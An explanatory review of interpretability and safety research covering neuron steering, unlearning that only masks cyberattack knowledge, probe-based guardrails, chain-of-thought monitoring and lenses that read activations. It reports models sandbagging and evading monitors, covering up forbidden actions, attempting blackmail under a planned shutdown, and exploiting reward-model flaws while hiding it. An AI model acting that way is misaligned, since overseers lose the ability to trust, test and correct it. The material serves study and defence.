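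Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, combined tracing with trial and error. They criticise attribution graphs for ranking parts of a model by how much they contributed to a word, since a part can contribute a lot without being either necessary or sufficient for that word. Their method searches for a small set of units that is sufficient. (They call these units neurons, although the tracing tool takes them from its substitute model.)

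1. Make many variants of a prompt by deleting or replacing words, and trace each one.
2. For each neuron, record its highest activation across the variants and its average contribution to the output word.
3. Starting with the neuron that contributes most, fix it at 6.5 times its highest activation. Keep it in the set only if the model now gives the original answer on more of the variants.
4. Stop when the model gives that answer on at least 90% of them, then drop any neuron that turns out to be unnecessary.

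They tested it on Gemma-2-2B with two tasks, judging whether film reviews are positive and completing factual statements. For comparison, they fixed the top neurons from the attribution graph, also at the strength that worked best. The table shows how often the model's answer stayed the same when the prompt changed.

| Neurons held fixed | Film reviews | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 from the graph | 46.4% | 48.0% |
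| Top 5 from the graph | 40.9% | 48.7% |
| Top 10 from the graph | 31.0% | 50.3% |
| WASD | 91.9% | 92.6% |

On the film reviews, WASD needed 1.5 neurons on average, and adding more neurons from the graph made its results worse. A list of the largest contributions is evidently a poor guide to what controls the output.

The comparison is biased towards WASD, though. Its search continues until a set of neurons passes the 90% mark, so the procedure is more or less designed to produce a score just above 90%. The graph's neurons did not have to pass this test. Fixing a neuron at 6.5 times its highest activation also puts the model far outside its usual range. At that strength, a neuron can force a word without being the reason the model normally chooses it. The instability scores on the film reviews were 0.048 for WASD and 0.052 for the graph's top ten, a difference well within the margin of error,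 although Yu and colleagues describe their explanations as more stable.

They also used the method to make the model answer English prompts in Chinese. WASD searched for neurons that guaranteed the output would meet this requirement, as judged by another language model. The neurons it found worked more reliably than the top five from an attribution graph, which often left the output in English or made it incoherent. In both experiments, the trace was useful for choosing which neurons to try first, but the choice of which to keep depended on the results of the trials.

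### A persona behind emergent misalignment

Explanations can also help after training has gone wrong. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful advice and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

OpenAI researchers looked for the cause later that year, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after this kind of fine-tuning and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose activity had increased most. When they steered the model with those features, the strongest effect came from a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o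 misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better.

This plausibly explains why such narrow training has such broad effects. GPT-4o had already learned from its training text to imitate villains, and a villain is one kind of character who would write insecure code. The fine-tuning apparently strengthened the whole character along with the coding habit. Shone and Dunlap similarly found, by studying neurons, that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired during the original training.

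However, the researchers also repaired the models by fine-tuning them on a few hundred harmless examples, which a developer could have tried without knowing about the feature. The advantage of knowing about it is that developers can also check for it during training, which could reveal kinds of misbehaviour that their test questions don't cover.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) tests whether ordinary MLP neurons are useful for steering without any training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons based on the texts that activate them and what they add to the output. Adding the chosen neurons' output vectors to the activations steered open models about as well as trained methods did, so this approach would make steering easier to set up but not stronger.

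Their study of unlearning is a better argument for looking inside a model. Unlearning methods retrain a model to forget dangerous material while keeping its other abilities. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 publicly available models that had been retrained this way. By the usual standard, the unlearning had worked. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the models' scores had fallen towards the level of guessing on WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could be useful in a cyberattack, while their general performance held up.

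The two researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

Examining the neurons revealed two ways this happens. The methods that score best on the standard test work like a backdoor. After unlearning, certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but stay weak on other text. Suppose such a neuron normally adds a vector of length 0.2 to a residual stream of length 20. At 50 times its usual activity, it adds a vector of length 10, so a few such neurons can mask the answer without removing it.

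With other methods, including gradient ascent (training the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability), the models seem to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. They also perform worse on unrelated text. In some of the models, resetting a small group of altered neurons to their original state restored the lost answers, while resetting random neurons had almost no effect.

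This is the same problem as the edited fact that remains at layer 15. Testing a model's outputs can't show whether it has forgotten something or still holds the knowledge under added noise, which someone who downloads the model may be able to remove. The study didn't test whether the recovered knowledge would help anyone carry out an attack, and it covered public models rather than Anthropic's commercial ones. Infobae also reports that the researchers doubt a trained model can completely forget such knowledge, because it is connected to so much else, and that they suggest separating out dangerous material during training.

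Examining the models' internals here showed that an intervention that had passed its tests was weaker than it looked, and roughly how someone could undo it. It did not provide a better way to make the models forget.

### How much understanding to aim for

These mixed results have divided researchers over what the field should try to achieve. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and steering vectors.

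The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders reconstruct activations, but had learned little about whether they were useful. Probes built on autoencoder features mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, and results on unlearning were also poor. The team still considers autoencoders good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but for a known concept it recommends collecting examples instead.

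It also gives reasons to doubt that anyone is close to a complete explanation. These include self-repair, the reconstruction error of learned features, and the drawbacks of models designed to be readable. It adds that current models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so there is far more to explain than the choice of one word.

The team's main example of success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Nobody had explained in detail how the model recognises a test, but when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did at least as well as autoencoder features.

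This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but the same example shows where more understanding would help. A steered model might misbehave because it no longer realises it is being tested, or because the vector disturbed something else. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. It also warns that researchers can become too good at the substitute task. A lie detector that has learned to spot explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies without saying so.

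Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. One of his arguments is that understanding saves time. A programmer can hunt for a bug by printing one value at a time, but a debugger often shows straight away that a basic assumption was wrong. Gao expects a real understanding of a model to help in the same way when several explanations fit its behaviour, for instance when researchers need to know whether it is scheming.

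Gao's other argument is that future models may be very different from today's, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He compares relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. He also argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work by checking whether circuits are getting simpler while remaining faithful. Drori's experiments make that measure less reassuring, because the search for small circuits sometimes put together a mechanism that the full model didn't use.

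The unlearning results support Gao's worry about fixes that nobody understands. They fit his larger claim less well, because Shone and Dunlap exposed those fixes with a fairly modest analysis of neurons, far short of a full account of the models. Guo and colleagues' edits to the lookup layers also needed only a partial explanation, though a good one. Gao's argument depends largely on whether a fix chosen through understanding lasts longer than one chosen by trial, but nobody seems to have tested this. One test would be to apply both fixes to a model and then train it further or move to its successor.

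People also disagree about how hard full understanding would be, and the outlook may have improved. In his essay on readable neurons, Cammarata describes InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. With ordinary improvements to its architecture, and no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If something similar held for large language models, readable models might need few extra resources. But an image model is a much easier case, and readable neurons don't guarantee better control. According to a comment quoted by thezvi, many of the most excited reactions came from people outside interpretability research, while researchers in the field, including Gao, thought the essay was merely fine.

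Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to promote the goal of full understanding, has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One practical reason he gives is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may catch fewer problems. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has recently spent much of its time investigating why. The team still does some basic research into how models think and generalise, but fully reverse-engineering networks is no longer its main goal.

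## What partial understanding adds to guardrails

A guardrail detects or blocks unwanted inputs and outputs of a deployed model. Most guardrails work only with text, but Anthropic and Google have built some that read the model's activations. These use probes, simple classifiers that learn to recognise a concept or a kind of behaviour from activations. A probe requires much less understanding than a circuit or an attribution graph, because its developers only need the activations to differ consistently between harmful and harmless requests.

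### What the usual guardrails miss

Developers normally start by training the model to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that current training methods are not robust enough to be the only protection.

Companies therefore add classifiers, usually smaller language models that read the user's prompt or the main model's answer and block anything harmful. Anthropic calls its versions Constitutional Classifiers because their training examples come from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block. The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier didn't see the prompt, so it could miss a harmful answer that looked safe on its own. For example, "Heat it gently for twenty minutes" might come from a recipe or from instructions for something dangerous.

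Classifiers also cost money and block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version, a pair of classifiers, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The team then built an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together while the model is still writing. Paid testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

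A third kind of guardrail uses a monitor, usually another language model, to check the model's chain of thought for signs that it is planning something forbidden. This can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but only if the model writes the plan down. Young's tests with planted hints showed that models leave out some of what decides their answers.

Skilled people who keep adapting their requests can still get past most of today's safeguards, including the probes described below.

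### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, developers collect examples of harmful and harmless conversations, run the model on them and save its activations. The probe then learns a list of weights w and an offset b that turn an activation vector x into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose activations have only two entries and training gives w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. For the activation (2, 1), the score before σ is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the probability is 73%. For (0.5, 1), the score is −1.25 and the probability is 22%. The developers also choose a threshold. At 50%, the probe flags only the first activation, and at 90% it flags neither. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

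The probe adds little computation because it reads activations that the model already computes to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per layer. A probe that reads every entry needs one multiplication and one addition for each, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights has to process the text itself, which takes about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe depends on one model's activations, so developers have to train a new one for each model, while a text classifier can guard several.

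A probe that monitors an answer as the model writes it is also hard to train, because the training labels apply to whole conversations, and a conversation can start harmlessly and become harmful later. If the same opening appears in one harmful and one harmless conversation, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

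Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. First, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time. If one token scores 8 by accident and the 15 around it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which corresponds to a probability of 20% instead of nearly 100%. Second, they gave each position in a conversation a weight in the training loss:

weight at position t = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

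Here z̄ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions. If a harmful conversation has the scores −3, −3 and 4 at three positions, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the opening low scores with almost no penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same formula gives the most weight to the position with the highest score, so training strongly discourages false alarms.

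On about 7,000 conversations in which testers tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The probe did best when it read every layer.

### Anthropic's cascade

The final system is a cascade, in which a cheap check screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. The probe monitors every conversation. If its score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two scores:

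final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, so the system made decisions but did not act on them. It passed 5.5% of requests to the classifier for a second check and would have refused 0.05% of all requests.

The table compares it with the earlier systems. A serious vulnerability is a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden test questions.

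| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well supported. The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and we would expect 1.7 at the previous cascade's rate, so the difference could easily be chance. The final system refuses 0.05% of traffic, which is slightly more than the previous cascade but far less than the original classifiers' 0.38%. Most of that drop came from changes other than the probe, because the team's own version of the original design refused only 0.073%.

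Anthropic has continued to reduce false alarms since then. It releases its strongest model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions explains. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A less capable Claude model answers the requests that Fable blocks. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. It is not clear how much of the improvement, if any, comes from probes.

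### A million exchanges, a hundred of them harmful

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and that a probe catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- It catches 95 harmful exchanges and misses 5.
- It wrongly flags 2% of 999,900 harmless exchanges, which is 19,998.

Only 95 of the 20,093 flags are correct, or about one in 211. A company that blocked everything the probe flagged would block nearly 20,000 harmless exchanges to stop 95 harmful ones. But if it sends the flagged exchanges to a more expensive check, it runs that check on only 2% of the traffic. Suppose the second check catches 90 of the 95 harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the harmless ones sent to it. The company then blocks 90 harmful exchanges and about 20 harmless ones, at roughly a fiftieth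 of the cost of running the second check on everything.

The five harmful exchanges that the probe missed never reach the second check, so improving that check would not catch them. Developers therefore set a low threshold for the first stage and accept many false alarms. OpenAI also uses a cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first stage is a fast classifier that detects high-risk topics, such as biology, rather than attempts to get around the safeguards.

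### Two safeguards that make the same mistakes

If each of two safeguards misses 10% of harmful requests, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that together they miss 1%. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the misses are independent. If both safeguards struggle with the same unusual requests, it could be much higher. It also matters how the company combines them. Some systems block a request when either safeguard flags it, while a simple cascade blocks it only when both do. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, each safeguard misses 100:

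| Requests that both miss | Total missed if either can block | Total missed if both must flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent) | 10 (1%) | 190 (19%) |
| 50 | 50 (5%) | 150 (15%) |
| 100 (the same ones) | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

So a cascade can miss more harmful requests than either of its checks would alone, though it saves money and reduces false alarms. Two safeguards that can each block a request catch more harmful requests, but their false alarms add up. Anthropic's combined score is a compromise between these designs, because a very high score from the probe can outweigh a classifier score that leans slightly towards harmless.

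Cunningham and colleagues compared the mistakes their safeguards made. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the test conversations less similarly than two text classifiers did, and they also worked better in combination. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the text classifiers miss, even though the probe and the classifiers learned from similar data. This is probably the best evidence that looking inside the model offers more than a check that needs less computation. But the lower correlation doesn't make the safeguards independent, so we can't simply multiply these miss rates either.

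### When the input changes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that read one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe scored each token and averaged the scores over the prompt. They trained it on short prompts and conversations. It missed almost every attack when the harmful request came with a large amount of computer code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

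The averaging explains why. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 6 and every other token scores −1. The average is 2.5 if the prompt has 50 other tokens, but −0.9996 if it has 900,000, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

One alternative is to use only the highest-scoring tokens, but a long prompt has many more tokens that could cause a false alarm. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same prompts.

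| | Average of all tokens | Highest-scoring tokens | Highest ten-token stretch | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 2.7% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 44.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 17.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

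The preferred probe solved most of the problem with long prompts without being trained on any, but it missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues combined each method's errors into one weighted score. A false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are so rare, while a false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than a missed attack. Different weights could change how the methods rank. The preferred probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.0%, and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much.

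They also tested a cascade with two thresholds. It lets a prompt through if the probe's score is low, blocks it if the score is high, and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash if the score is in between. The cascade had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used these findings to add probes to public versions of Gemini.

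### Detecting without explaining

None of these systems depends on knowing how the model represents a harmful request or what it does with that information. Anthropic's probe was trained largely to match the judgements of a larger text classifier. Google DeepMind designed some of its probes with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the best-scoring versions are kept. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and found one that did roughly as well as the team's own. Late in the process, the best-scoring programs contained puzzling comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", but the probes still worked.

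Conversely, a successful probe explains little about the model. Barez and colleagues recount that between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to catalogue what they could read from a network's activations, such as a sentence's length or grammatical categories. But Naseem notes in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) that an accurate probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

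It often doesn't matter for a guardrail whether the model itself uses the signal that a probe detects. If the probe reliably recognises requests for help with an attack, a company can block them. The lack of an explanation becomes a problem when the inputs change. Like a steering vector built from poorly matched examples, a probe may have picked up an incidental difference, such as informal wording, and would then miss a formally worded request. Developers can look for such failures by testing, as Kramár and colleagues did, but they can't be sure they have tried the right inputs. Only the failure on long prompts is easy to explain, and that explanation comes from the probe's formula rather than from any discovery about Gemini.

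### Probes for deception

A harmful request is visible in the text, so a person or a text classifier could in principle recognise it without a probe. The systems at Anthropic and Google therefore mainly show that probes can do the same job with little compute. Deception is a harder test because it may not be evident from the text alone.

The published evidence is encouraging but limited. Kramár and colleagues cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) as showing that linear probes can detect deceptive intent. But Naseem writes that such lie detectors, while reasonably accurate, are less reliable with sophisticated deception and with models trained to avoid detection.

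Training a probe to detect lies is difficult partly because good examples are hard to find. A false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie, so a probe trained on false answers might detect errors or uncertainty instead. Researchers can tell a model to lie and train the probe on the results, but the probe might then learn to recognise the instruction, which would be absent if a model deceived people for its own reasons. Developers can measure how many requests about cyberattacks a probe misses, but they can't do the same for this kind of deception without confirmed cases.

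### As written reasoning reveals less

Such probes would be more valuable if reading the chain of thought stopped working. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Gizmodo notes that some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which has since reported a decline in monitorability in one of its own models.

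That model, GPT-6 Astra, is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Forkast reports that OpenAI's score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got past them while carrying out sabotage. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

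These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI asked the model to hide what it was doing. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. The monitors also did better when a task required a lot of reasoning, presumably because the model then has to write more of its reasoning down. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to check a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

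Anthropic has a related problem with Claude Mythos 5.2, because the model is good at solving problems without written reasoning. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card, reports that Anthropic also found it more capable of acting covertly, though not enough to change the company's view that the risk is low. Compared with earlier models, its output more often includes a suspicion that it is being tested. Some of this awareness may not appear in the output, and Anthropic looks for it with tools that put internal states into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these readouts linked awareness of a test to one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts.

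A probe can monitor a model that writes down none of its reasoning, because it works on the activations the model must compute to produce an answer. But a model can represent an unwritten plan in a way that no existing probe recognises. Developers trained the probes for cyberattacks and weapons on thousands of labelled examples, and they have no comparable examples of unwritten plans.

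## Using internal evidence in safety audits and investigations

A probe can detect only what its developers trained it to detect, but auditors, who examine a model for safety problems, often don't know in advance what the problem is. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods that suit this kind of search because they turn activations into words without anyone choosing the words beforehand. The company had set itself a deadline in April 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he wanted the field to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

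### The Jacobian lens

A simple way to read an activation from the middle of a model is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final vector, and see which words score highest. Researchers call this the logit lens. It works well in the last layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model represents things in different coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for the difference with one matrix per layer:

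Jₗ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t]

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The first line describes how much the final vector at position t′ changes when the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly. E is an average over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. In the second line, W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling.

Suppose an activation is (1, 2), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "eight". The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 1 and "eight" a score of 2. But if each unit of the activation's second entry usually adds 2 to the final vector's first entry, and each unit of the activation's first entry usually adds 1 to the final vector's second entry, then Jₗhₗ is (4, 1) and "spider" scores highest.

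Averaging over many texts matters because the gradient on one prompt also depends on how the model uses the information for that prompt. After averaging, the highest-scoring words are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The lens can therefore show words that the model never writes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this step, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. If the vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7). After the exchange, the model answered "6". On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the middle step for a random alternative produced the answer matching that alternative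 in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" vector might have contained a little of "8", which would make the result less interesting. But swapping the middle step worked best in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to use "spider" before it works out the number.

The researchers also represented each middle step by averaging activations from several prompts that imply it. They split this representation into a part that the lens can express as a sum of up to 25 word vectors, and a remainder.

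| What they swapped | Share of the representation's variance | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Part the lens can express | about 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | about 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held fixed | about 85–90% | 6% |

The lens reads a small part of the activation that matters a great deal for multi-step reasoning but much less for other tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

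They then removed the ten most active word vectors at each position. When they did this across the most layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden middle step fell to near zero, but the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging sentiment. It also coped better with maths problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them in its activations.

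About 25 word vectors are typically active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens shows almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers, and some readings from later layers make no sense. It has no single entry for concepts that take several tokens, such as "prompt injection". Its output is a list of words without grammar, so "user", "lie" and "assistant" could mean that the user is lying to the assistant or that the assistant is lying to the user.

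The paper compares these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available to many parts of the brain. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the lens finds something significant whether or not that comparison holds. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but it is still unclear how well the method works on smaller models.

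In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in a text give very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, computes a matrix for each, and learns how to weight them, which mostly means discarding the worst clusters. It also computes gradients with a better method, taken from another variant, the R-lens. In preliminary tests, it showed middle steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

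### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that gives short paragraphs instead of single words. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Each round of training has four steps:

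1. Save an activation h from one layer of the original model as it reads a text.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of h.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector ĥ, and compute the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and adjust the verbaliser to make the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely.

If the activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor turns "a rhyme about a rabbit" into (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.08. If it turns "a legal contract" into (1, 0), the error is 0.80. The verbaliser therefore learns to prefer the rabbit. The team scores the whole system by

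variance explained = 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A system that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, and some early versions drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. The team therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To check whether the finished descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the descriptions seem to convey information mainly through their ordinary meaning.

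The descriptions contain invented details. When the team ran the method on a text about Korean historical records, the description named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more often right than names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims also harms reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this difference is too noisy to settle individual cases. All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Investigators have no equivalent way to check claims about what the model suspects or intends, and the verbaliser, itself a language model, may add its own inferences.

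Interventions provide some indirect evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rabbit rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", then had the reconstructor turn the original and edited descriptions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activation as a steering vector. The model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd.

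The method is also slow, because each description is about 500 tokens long. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating five million tokens, so auditors can only sample from long transcripts.

### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic had already shown that subtracting a steering vector for test awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often. In one such test, the blackmail scenario with the affair and the planned shutdown, the Jacobian lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" at the shutdown announcement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

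The researchers removed the vectors for 28 words and word fragments of this last kind, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". They then ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

| | Unchanged | Vectors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The model usually wrote in its reasoning that it recognised this test, so the lens was not needed to discover that. The lens was useful for finding out what the model would do if it did not recognise the test. The results showed that its perfect score was partly due to this recognition, but it still refused in 93% of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

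The 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would attempt blackmail in real life. Words like "scenario" and "experiment" have many other uses, so removing their vectors may disturb more than the model's recognition of a test. A developer could also write more realistic tests, which requires no access to activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Signs of test awareness in the model's activations fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

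Internal evidence is more useful when a model writes nothing about being tested. For each transcript from Claude Opus 4.6, the team described the activations at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

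These rates are useful for comparing evaluations but hard to interpret on their own. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, checking 50 per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness that the model expresses openly. On the blackmail test, it found less than the model's own writing revealed, because most of the random tokens fell outside the short passage about being tested. Anthropic plans to include the check in future pre-release audits.

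### Finding a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem deliberately planted in a language model. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a made-up Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

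Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

The comparison suggests that more access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from activations and how much from training data. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents equipped with an autoencoder. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't, which suggests that the autoencoder was useful mainly for searching those documents.

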